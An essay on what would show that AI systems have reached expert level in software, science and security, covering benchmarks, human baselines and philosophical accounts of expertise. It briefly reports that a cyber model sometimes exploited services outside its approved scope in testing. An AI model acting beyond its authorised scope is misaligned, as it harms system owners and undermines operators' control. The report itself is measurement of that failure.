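# Have AI systems reached expert level in software engineering, science and security, and what would show it?

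## What does it mean to call a person or a machine an expert?

An expert is someone whose knowledge or skill in a field goes well beyond what most people have. Engineers have applied the word to software since the "expert systems" of the 1960s to 1980s. The question of whether machines deserve it has become more pressing now that the strongest AI systems score as well as human specialists, or better, on many tests of programming, science and computer security. Some observers conclude that these systems are now competent practitioners in those fields. Others object that the systems may have been trained on the answers, that the tests cover too little of the work, or that the scores reflect only skill at predicting text.

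This disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the word "expert", which people use for different things. In the strict sense, expert-level performance means matching the results of qualified human specialists on a stated task, under stated conditions and at a stated reliability. Public claims rarely state all three.

### One claim, four readings

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws in software, to a small group of vetted customers. The company called it "a major leap in security research", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI said the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. It also said the model had produced working exploits (programs that use a flaw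 to break into a system) for 948 flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. On the ExploitGym test, the model scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

OpenAI supplied all of these figures, and neither report includes results for human security researchers on the same tasks. Someone who concludes from these figures that GPT-6 Cyber works at expert level could mean any of four things.

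The least demanding standard is test accuracy, which a system meets if it gets as many test items right as specialists do. The ExploitGym score would support this if specialists had taken the same items and scored about 48.5%. A comparison with an older model can't show that a system meets this standard. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI called its general model GPT-6 Astra "state of the art" in software engineering, cybersecurity and science, but that phrase can't show it either, because it only ranks a model among other models.

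A speaker might instead mean that a system does bounded work as well as an ordinary practitioner would. In bounded work, somebody else has defined the task, supplied the materials and settled what a finished result looks like. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) gives a good example from accounting, which is outside the three fields. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to build tests and training data for AI developers, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts across four tasks and took under ten minutes each time. Barton limits the claim to medium-length, well-defined tasks, which matters because defining the task is often a good part of an accountant's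 work.

Saying that a system can do a whole job as reliably as a professional is a much bigger claim. A security tester has to agree with a client on which systems to attack, look for weaknesses nobody has pointed out, judge which of them matter, write them up, and do this week after week without breaking anything. OpenAI has published results on one part of this job. In tests without a deployment prompt, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, or about one failure in 1,400 tests compared with one in 18.

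The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whole jobs. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI gave AI systems 240 paid projects from the freelance platform Upwork, which had taken people 29 hours on average. Professionals then judged whether each result was as good as the freelancer's. Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, led the ranking of 10 November 2026, with 41.3% of its results meeting that standard, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). In October 2025, the best model scored 2.5%. But the test leaves out conversations with the client and assignments that run for months.

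Finally, "expert" can mean someone who adds something new that the field accepts. The Firefox flaws are evidence of this kind of expertise. Nobody had an answer key for them, and Mozilla's engineers, who had to judge how serious the reports were, began adding fixes to the browser.

Evidence that a system meets one of these readings does not show that it meets another, even a less demanding one. On a benchmark of attacks on web applications, GPT-6 Cyber had a recall of 40.3%, which means that it found about four in ten of the flaws it should have found, yet it also produced discoveries in Firefox that Mozilla accepted. Many human professionals, by contrast, do the whole job dependably for decades and never discover anything.

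### How a benchmark produces a score

Most claims about AI capability rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. HumanEval, which OpenAI introduced in July 2021, is a very simple one. *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), describes it as 164 hand-written programming problems. The model reads a description of what a short piece of code should do and writes the code. A program then runs the code against tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI's Codex model had a pass rate of 28.8% with one attempt per problem, or about 47 of the 164. Models have since improved so much that, according to the review, the early benchmarks no longer distinguish between them.

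The number of attempts changes what a pass rate means. If a system has a probability *p* of solving a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all of them succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.9 and ten attempts, at least one success is practically certain, but the chance of ten successes is only about 35%. One success may be enough for a researcher looking for a single flaw, but an employer who hands over the same kind of task every day cares whether every attempt succeeds.

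Newer benchmarks mostly test agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a terminal or a browser and use the results to decide what to do next. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, so a score measures both together. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark covering 11 professional domains, on which the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12% and GPT-6 Astra came third at 9.6%. Each model ran in its own developer's agent software where possible, with a limit of eight hours per task, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). The ranking also depends on the test conditions. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that made the benchmark, thinks safety filters held both models back, and GPT-6 Astra moves to first place when the firm leaves out the three domains in which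 the filters intervened.

The grader, which decides whether an answer counts, can be a program, another model or a human reviewer. Google DeepMind and the testing firm Artificial Analysis built a benchmark called MKA from 200 professional projects, each of which would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours, and wrote detailed criteria for every one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.6%. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) points out that this is the weighted average share of requirements met in the harder part of the test, not the share of projects finished without a fault. A system could meet more than half of the criteria on every project and never deliver one that a client could use. The same model's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index does count whole projects, so the two percentages would measure different things even if the tasks were the same.

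None of this tells anyone how a specialist would have done. For that a benchmark needs a human baseline: the measured result of people on the same tasks, with their qualifications and working conditions stated. The choice of people can decide the outcome. In Mercor's study the accountants' accuracy ranged from 0% to about 90%. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, reached about 69% on the same tasks, which puts it far ahead of the average accountant and behind the best human results. Whether it had "matched accountants" is a question about which accountants. (Whether tasks and graders capture the ability they are supposed to capture is the separate problem of validity.)

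### How developers make the systems

Current models are first trained to predict text. Developers collect an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log P(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. Each term is close to zero when the model gave the actual next token a probability near 1, and grows large as that probability approaches 0.

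Developers can then train the model further on narrower material. Michels and colleagues recount that OpenAI made Codex by continuing to train GPT-3, its general text model from 2020, on 159 gigabytes of Python code. Training on examples of instructions and good replies turns a predictor into an assistant. OpenAI released one such assistant, ChatGPT, to the public in November 2022.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable. The model no longer has to imitate an existing text, since any route that passes the check earns the reward. This kind of training produced "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. It works best where checking is easy and reliable, such as testing whether code passes its tests, a mathematical answer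 matches the known one, or an exploit opens the target. These tasks also suit benchmarks with automatic graders, but there is no such check for whether a research question was worth asking.

### Three accounts of human expertise

People judged one another's expertise long before benchmarks existed, and sociologists, psychologists and philosophers have tried to say what those judgements should be based on.

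The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans wanted to know who should have a say in technical decisions. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they argued that expertise is something real that people acquire by working at it, whereas many of their colleagues treated "expert" as a label that society hands out. They started from their own fieldwork. A sociologist who sets out to study physicists begins with no expertise in physics. After long conversation with them, the sociologist may gain interactional expertise, which is enough to talk with the physicists in a way that interests them and to analyse what they do. The sociologist hardly ever gains contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to the physics itself. Collins and Evans later widened "contributory expertise" to cover doing any activity competently.

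Their main example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. Government scientists advised the farmers on how to treat their flocks. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how hill sheep live and how rainwater behaves on the fells, and they had farmed near a nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans credit them with contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded the scientists'. The scientists could have absorbed it if they had learned enough about the farmers' world to talk with them properly, but they were reluctant to do so. On this account, certificates do little to establish who is an expert. Collins and Evans argue that experience is not sufficient either, because someone can have huge experience of lying in bed in the morning without becoming an expert at it.

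The two kinds of expertise call for different evidence. Interactional expertise shows in conversation. In a later summary on a Cardiff University research page, Collins and Evans say the idea links what people can say to their practical experience. The summary also describes the Imitation Game, a method for studying how groups that differ in culture or experience relate to one another. A judge who belongs to a group questions a real member and a pretender, and tries to tell them apart. Passing would not establish contributory expertise. To establish that, one has to examine the work and whether it adds to what people already in the field can do.

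Recognised experts sometimes turn out to be unremarkable performers, which is a problem for researchers, who had long picked their experts by reputation, education and years in the job. *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, by the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson (2006), gives several examples. Highly experienced programmers did not always beat computer science students on programming tasks, and physics professors at Berkeley were not consistently better than students at introductory physics problems. General physicians became less accurate at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays the longer they had been out of training. Ericsson and his colleague Jacqui Smith had therefore proposed in 1991 to study only people who show "reproducibly superior performance on representative, authentic tasks in their field". Three decades later, Harwell and Southwick still listed the belief that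 reputation or experience identifies expert performers among the common misconceptions about this approach.

Researchers find situations that capture the essence of the work, recreate them under controlled conditions, and give the same ones to experts and less skilled people. Chess players choose the best move in positions from masters' games that are not publicly available. Typists get the same text and the same amount of time. Musicians play a piece and then try to repeat their performance exactly. The experts' renditions vary much less from one to the next.

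Of the three accounts, this one best suits benchmarks, because it calls for a standardised test as evidence. But Ericsson requires performance to be reproducible, so one brilliant result is not enough, and tasks to be representative, which a convenient exercise may not be. Performance must also be "superior" to the ordinary practitioner's, and Ericsson thinks most professionals reach an average level and stay there for the rest of their careers. A system that equals the average accountant on bounded work would not meet this standard.

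Both accounts assume a judge who can recognise good work. Most people who hear a claim about AI and kernel exploits cannot, and their position is the subject of a paper by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply it to new questions. It isn't enough to be slightly less wrong than everybody else. He also allows a weak sense of the word, for someone who knows the evidence and the state of the debate but may be wrong about the main questions. (Goldman's definition speaks of beliefs, which would raise a further problem for machines. By 2018 he had turned to a functional account, on which, as *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* explains, an expert is someone with the capacity to help laypeople cognitively.)

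His question is how a novice can decide between two experts who disagree, and he examines five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by "meta-experts", people who judge expertise, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help in judging who knows more, because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't check them. The novice can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. But Goldman warns against reading much into a quick, smooth reply, because a good debater can give one without knowing more.

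He uses probabilities to show why a second expert's agreement may add no evidence. Let X be an expert who believes some hypothesis H. The support that X's belief gives to H depends on the ratio P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false). When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply this ratio by P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false). If Y always follows X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether H is true or false. So if a thousand disciples believe whatever their guru believes, their agreement adds no support beyond the guru's own belief. Likewise, agreement among AI models that learned from much the same text would be weak evidence to the extent that they share their mistakes.

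Goldman thinks credentials also rest on agreement, since the certifying authority approves people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. As for interests, he cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's figures for its own model and Mercor's for a kind of test that it sells, though it doesn't make the figures false.

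Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot check an expert's answers when they are given may be able to count the correct ones later, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and open to everyone at another. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who has no idea what is wrong with an engine can tell that it runs after the mechanic has fixed it. The mechanic could have tried countless things, so repeated success is unlikely to be luck.

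Some people doubt that laypeople can judge between experts well enough to matter. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that they should give up trying to settle experts' disputes. Goldman himself concedes that a juror cannot go out and collect the past results of two rival witnesses. Track records also take time to build, and in some fields it takes much longer to find out who was right. An exploit works or fails within minutes, but a scientific hypothesis can stay in dispute for decades.

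## Do high scores show participation in a field or only text prediction?

A customer who trusts a mechanic because the engines run afterwards is inferring a skill from its results. The case for treating AI systems as competent practitioners relies on the same inference:

1. Some tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program, proving a theorem or breaking into a test network, demand the skills of the field they come from.
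2. AI systems solve many tasks of this kind that are new to them. They do so by acting on the code, the proof or the network, looking at what happens and correcting their mistakes.
3. The best explanation of this success is that the systems have the skills.
4. A system that has a field's skills and uses them on the field's problems takes part in the field.

The first three steps form an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals do. Such an inference is never conclusive, but to block it a critic needs a rival explanation that fits the facts at least as well, not just a demonstration that success without skill is conceivable. Contamination is an obvious candidate, since a system that has already been exposed to the answers can give them without skill. Philosophers have mostly argued about the more general question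 of whether behaviour of any kind can justify crediting a machine with an ability.

### The *Nature* comment and its tiers of evidence

In February 2026, four researchers concluded in a comment in *Nature* that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind systems such as ChatGPT, already have general intelligence. The four are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, quotes their reasoning in its report *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They argue that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that the evidence accumulates without any one test being decisive. They want machines to be judged by the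 same standard.

Erika Johnson summarises their criteria in the University of California's account. General intelligence takes breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It does not take perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability. The evidence comes in three tiers:

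- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. (In a separate study from March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.)
- The expert tier covers gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve.

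The comment says that the best models have met the first two.

These tiers leave out the level of expertise that most scientists have. Olympiad medals reward correct solutions to set problems, so they are mostly evidence of test accuracy. The next tier requires a scientific revolution. Nearly all working scientists fall between the two. Their papers pass review and colleagues use some of the results, but none of their work is revolutionary. The question of whether AI systems have joined a field is about this middle level.

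Several philosophers also objected to using general intelligence as the target. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that the comment starts from a human standard, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, and then dismisses objections about tasks that need a body as "anthropocentric bias". *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post, argues that the question itself is flawed, because human-level intelligence is a mix of many abilities and a system can have some without the others. That is a good reason to ask here about particular skills instead of general intelligence.

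### What the training objective settles

Critics who call LLMs "stochastic parrots" hold that the models merely recombine patterns from their training text. They argue that because developers trained the models to predict the next token, that is all the models do.

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature* about the comment, objects to how Chen and his co-authors compare the human mind with an LLM. They treat both as black boxes and compare the outputs. Vannacci thinks the comparison is false because only the mind is a black box. Nobody fully understands how minds produce intelligent behaviour, and there is no alternative explanation for that behaviour. But people built LLMs and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is sufficient to explain what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence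 to the explanation. Vannacci allows that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but says that establishing it would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

This argument has two weaknesses. The first is that "optimisation of token prediction" describes what training rewards but doesn't explain how a finished model gets from a bug report to a working repair. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes this point with evidence from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. A model can reduce its prediction errors by counting which words follow which, by memorising passages, or by forming internal representations of the things the text is about. A phenomenon called grokking shows that the training objective doesn't determine which method a model uses.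 In one case, a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday, and a network that had seemed only to memorise its training examples abruptly became good at examples it had not seen, although the objective had not changed. When this happens, the network's internal complexity usually falls, as if a compact rule had replaced the memorised examples.

The other weakness of Vannacci's test is that it would eventually disqualify people. If neuroscience were complete, it would explain every movement of a surgeon's hand. The surgeon would still be just as skilled, because the same movements can be explained by both mechanism and skill.

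The premise that models only learn to predict text is also out of date, as a contributor pointed out in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a long discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and a model rewarded when the tests pass is no longer learning to continue somebody's text. In the same discussion, a researcher in computational mathematics and machine learning objected that models built on correlations can interpolate between known cases but break down when they extrapolate beyond them. The reply was that nobody can draw this line for an LLM, because its inputs have so many dimensions that practically every new one falls outside the region its training examples span. Another contributor accepted that LLMs only interpolate, but added that people do the same most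 of the time, even in science. If that is right, being limited to interpolation would restrict what models can discover but leave most ordinary professional work within their reach.

### Maudlin's look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the inference from behaviour altogether. In the Daily Nous discussion he asks readers to imagine a look-up table so large that it holds a suitable reply to anything a person could type. The table would pass every typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Only the people who compiled it were. (Ned Block, another philosopher, described such a system in 1981, and it is now known as "Blockhead".)

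This objection to defining intelligence by output is hard to answer. It is weaker against inferring intelligence as the best explanation of the output, because nobody could build the table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 inputs of just 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin grants that the table is impracticable but considers this irrelevant. He argues that once an unintelligent system can produce the behaviour in principle, its size is an open question, and he thinks LLMs prove that it can be quite small. But that assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which the argument was meant to show.

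Maudlin's better argument is about background knowledge. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but should stop relying on glances after learning that skilled forgers have been making imitation fruit. Likewise, when a person talks sensibly about physics, the listener knows that a human brain is producing the words and that nobody is feeding the speaker lines over a phone. When a computer does the same, the listener knows that a large team of engineers built it. He says that taking this into account is not prejudice against machines, because an inference to the best explanation should use all the available evidence.

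Passing an exam can be much weaker evidence of skill for a machine than for a person. Goldman's probability ratio, here P(success | skill) / P(success | no skill), measures the strength of that evidence. Suppose skilled people pass an exam 90% of the time and unskilled people 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person is skilled by 90. Suppose skilled machines also pass 90% of the time, but machines without the skill pass 45% of the time because they were trained on thousands of similar exams. A pass then only doubles the odds that a machine is skilled.

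But the ratio depends on the test as well as on the machine. Stored text helps a lot with exam questions but much less with making an exploit work against a flaw that nobody had described before, where the machine's chance of succeeding without skill may be nearly as low as a person's. Maudlin told another commenter that performance alone, however good, could never persuade him that a machine is intelligent. One can agree with him about intelligence and still think that enough successes on tasks like the exploit establish a skill.

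### Looking for the mechanism

If the way a system works is relevant evidence, research on how models work ought to count. It points in two directions.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work on people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels each relevant example as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation is correct. A keystone works equally well for LLMs if they can only misinterpret concepts in the ways people do. If they can misinterpret them in other ways,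 a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong, which the paper calls a "potemkin", after the sham villages.

To look for potemkins, the researchers had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined 94.2% of them correctly. On the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing a new example under given constraints, and 40% of those that involved editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether an example fitted, a reported failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

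*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects mainly that the study has no human baseline. Plenty of students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not prove understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this with examples, not measurements. The critic also thinks that the guessing scale makes the numbers look worse than they are. This is fair for the classification tasks, but the critic also halves the other two rates, which the paper had not doubled. Even after halving them, the critic doubts that people would fail so often.

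All seven models are now old, and the concepts come from outside programming, science and security, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems in those fields. The reasoning about keystones does not depend on the percentages, and it still gives a reason to discount a machine's correct explanations and look at what it can do. Correct use of a concept also calls for some caution. If a person uses a concept correctly a handful of times, that is usually enough to show that they understand it. But when the researchers enlarged the keystone, so that a model had to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly, its success on ten further examples improved only modestly.

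Interpretability research also supports the case for skill. Researchers in this field look for "features", patterns of activity inside a model that respond to one particular thing. Beckmann and Queloz report that Tarng and colleagues identified a feature for eyes in 2025. It responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)", and to lines of SVG, a code for drawing pictures, that draw eyes. Tallying word sequences would not explain why these are grouped together. The feature links code to what it draws, which is a small part of what a programmer has to know.

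A feature that responds to eyes might still have no effect on the model's output. Researchers can test this by changing its activation. In 2024 researchers took a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and set its activation to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Features of this kind therefore help produce the output.

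Beckmann and Queloz think that a single LLM contains memorised fragments, word statistics and crude rules of thumb alongside these more sophisticated structures, and that we should ask which of them produced a given result. They do not conclude that LLMs understand things as people do. This mixture may explain how GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme and then fail to rhyme. It also means that evidence of good mechanisms on one task doesn't show that the model uses them on another.

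### Is machine expertise mathematically impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) think that no amount of such evidence could be enough. Their essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* defends the thesis of their earlier book that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the organism in its natural and social surroundings, and that complex systems behave in non-ergodic ways.

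A process is ergodic if its average over time, along a single history, equals the average across all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith give a gamble as an example of a non-ergodic process. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But over time a typical player's money is multiplied by √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%, so almost everyone ends up with next to nothing.

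Training a machine learning model minimises its average error on *n* examples, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. Developers want this average to be a good estimate of the model's error in use, which it is only if the training examples and the cases met in use come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith write *D*₀ for the training distribution and *D*₁ for the one in use, and express a mismatch as *D*₁ ∪ *D*₀ ≠ *D*₀, which roughly means that the model will meet cases its training did not cover. They hold that this mismatch always exists in human affairs.

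Even if it is, it only follows that good results in training and testing provide "no guarantee" of good results later, as they say. A system without a guarantee can still succeed most of the time, and we can only find out how often by observing it.

Non-ergodicity does not imply the mismatch. In the gamble, the players' money is non-ergodic, but the multipliers come from the same distribution in every round, so anyone with a record of past rounds could work out the rule and predict that nearly all players will lose. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may well be right, but then the difference comes from the complexity, and the mathematics of ergodicity adds little support for the conclusion.

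People are also a problem for the argument, because they too learn from limited experience and meet situations it did not cover. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately to these "without any preparation". As materialists, they must accept that at least one kind of physical system can do this. To rule out machines, they must also claim that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain. They may be right, because an exact simulation would have to start from the quantum state of about 10^26 particles. But a machine can do an expert's work without being a model of the expert. Chess programs beat every human player without simulating a grandmaster's brain.

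Still, a fixed benchmark samples one set of conditions and can't show what a system will do when they change, as they constantly do in software and security. Landgrebe and Smith are also more moderate about the evidence than their title suggests. They say it would be a mistake to treat flawed benchmarks as proof of their thesis, and they grant in a footnote that LLMs are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output, which is a condition good software teams also apply to human work.

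### What scientists never write down

The sociologist Harry Collins, who distinguished interactional from contributory expertise, has been arguing with AI researchers since long before LLMs. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he argued in 1990 that the expert systems of the time could not hold knowledge embedded in social practice, and in 2018 that deep learning, however good at recognising patterns, does not acquire social understanding. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins acknowledges startling improvements in how models handle language, but objects that they produce fabrications as fluently as facts. He thinks learning from the internet cannot replace growing up among people.

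His most specific argument comes from physics. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) revisit a 2014 study in which scientists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper on gravitational waves. Their reasons came largely from tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. The scientists had picked it up through conversations, mostly spoken, within closed groups of experts. Collins and Thorne argue that LLMs cannot, or at least currently do not, access these conversations.

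Brian Leiter makes a similar argument about law on his blog. Judges sometimes decide cases on policy or political grounds, then write opinions that mention only legal grounds. A model trained on those opinions is never exposed to the real reasons, and Leiter reports that law professors find that LLMs decide cases more like law students than judges. One of his readers replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, but ignorance of how a profession really works is a serious defect in someone who claims to belong to it.

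*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) defends the opposite view, that LLMs can have tacit knowledge. It uses the term in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, for rules that a system represents implicitly and that causally affect its behaviour, though Davies himself denied that neural networks had such knowledge. This does not really answer Collins. The eye feature might well be tacit knowledge as Davies defines it, but the gravitational-wave physicists' knowledge of whom to take seriously belonged to a group, and inspecting one member's internal rules would not reveal it.

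Collins and Thorne's word "currently" makes their objection partly about access. One way to find out how much of the problem is access and how much is something deeper would be for a laboratory to record its meetings and give a model the transcripts. The problem also matters more for some tasks than others. A scientist who can't tell which papers to ignore will waste months, but an exploit works or fails regardless of whether its author knows the field's gossip.

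### Understanding, competence and participation

Much of this debate makes little progress because the parties are answering different questions. Vannacci and Maudlin doubt that LLMs understand anything or think. Collins doubts that LLMs belong to the communities whose work they imitate. A company that wants its software repaired may not care about either question, as long as the repairs keep working.

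Whether a system understands a subject depends largely on the definition of understanding. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define it by performance alone. The system must earn a passing average on questions about the subject, say 0.7, and almost never give a ridiculous answer, say less than once in a thousand questions. They found that LLMs at the time met this standard only for very narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries. Beckmann and Queloz look for internal structure that connects facts, while Maudlin wants the system to work in a way appropriately similar to ours. The same model could therefore meet one of these definitions and fail another without anyone being mistaken about the model.

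*Competence* is easier to test. A system is competent at a kind of task if it succeeds reliably across the cases that task covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's rule is a good standard for competence, even if one rejects it as a definition of understanding, because an employer minds one absurd blunder more than several mediocre answers. The rule is also demanding, since a tester would have to draw about 3,000 questions at random and see no ridiculous answers to be 95% confident that the true rate of such answers is below one in a thousand. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred questions.

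*Participation*, so far the vaguest of these ideas, can be defined in a way that anyone can check. A system participates in a field to the extent that its output passes the checks the field applies to its own members' work, and people in the field then use it. In software, a project's maintainers decide whether to accept a proposed change. In mathematics, referees or a proof-checking program check the argument. In security, the company responsible for a program confirms a reported flaw and fixes it. The flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox count as participation in this sense, whether or not the model understands them.

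Both halves of the definition are necessary. A correct result that nobody wants contributes little. Researchers who used AI on open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős acknowledge this, cautioning in a passage quoted on Leiter Reports that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions they solved. Conversely, if a firm deploys code without reading it, people are using the output but nobody in the field has checked it.

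The definition also shows why the last step of the argument from scores is wrong. A high benchmark score can be good evidence of competence without being evidence of participation. For example, a mathematician who solves hard problems at home and shows nobody the solutions has the field's skills and uses them on its problems, but contributes nothing until somebody else sees the work.

A count of accepted results should come with the number of rejected results, since somebody has to read those too, and a measure of how much of the work people did. If a researcher chose the problem, threw away nine answers out of ten and rewrote the last one, the field has accepted a joint effort. A system can participate in a field without choosing its own problems, which is a further and rarer ability. Junior engineers spend most of their time on work that others assign, and nobody doubts that they work in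 engineering. Some critics say a system must set its own goals to participate. The *Nature* comment concedes that present LLMs don't, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

Acceptance of a paper can also be weaker evidence for a machine than for a person, for the reason Mancoridis and colleagues give about exams. Referees rarely check every line. They rely on spot checks, which work because human authors make mistakes in familiar places. A machine may make its mistakes where no referee would think to look, even if it makes none in the usual places. A check that covers everything, such as a program that verifies each step of a proof, does not have this weakness.

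## How are AI systems compared with human experts?

Calling a system expert, and not just reliable, requires a human baseline. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which studies how models compare with people, Wei and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support solid comparisons. They published a checklist for improving them.

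### What a fair comparison needs

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers using a human baseline report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. Developers without a baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point, such as expert judgements or older models' scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three gave some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

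These details can determine whether the AI or the human scores higher. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Either could be used as "the human score", but each result comes from a single person, so we don't know how other students or medallists would have done. The human score of 72.4% on OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, comes from computer science students who did not know the software. People who use those programs every day would presumably do better.

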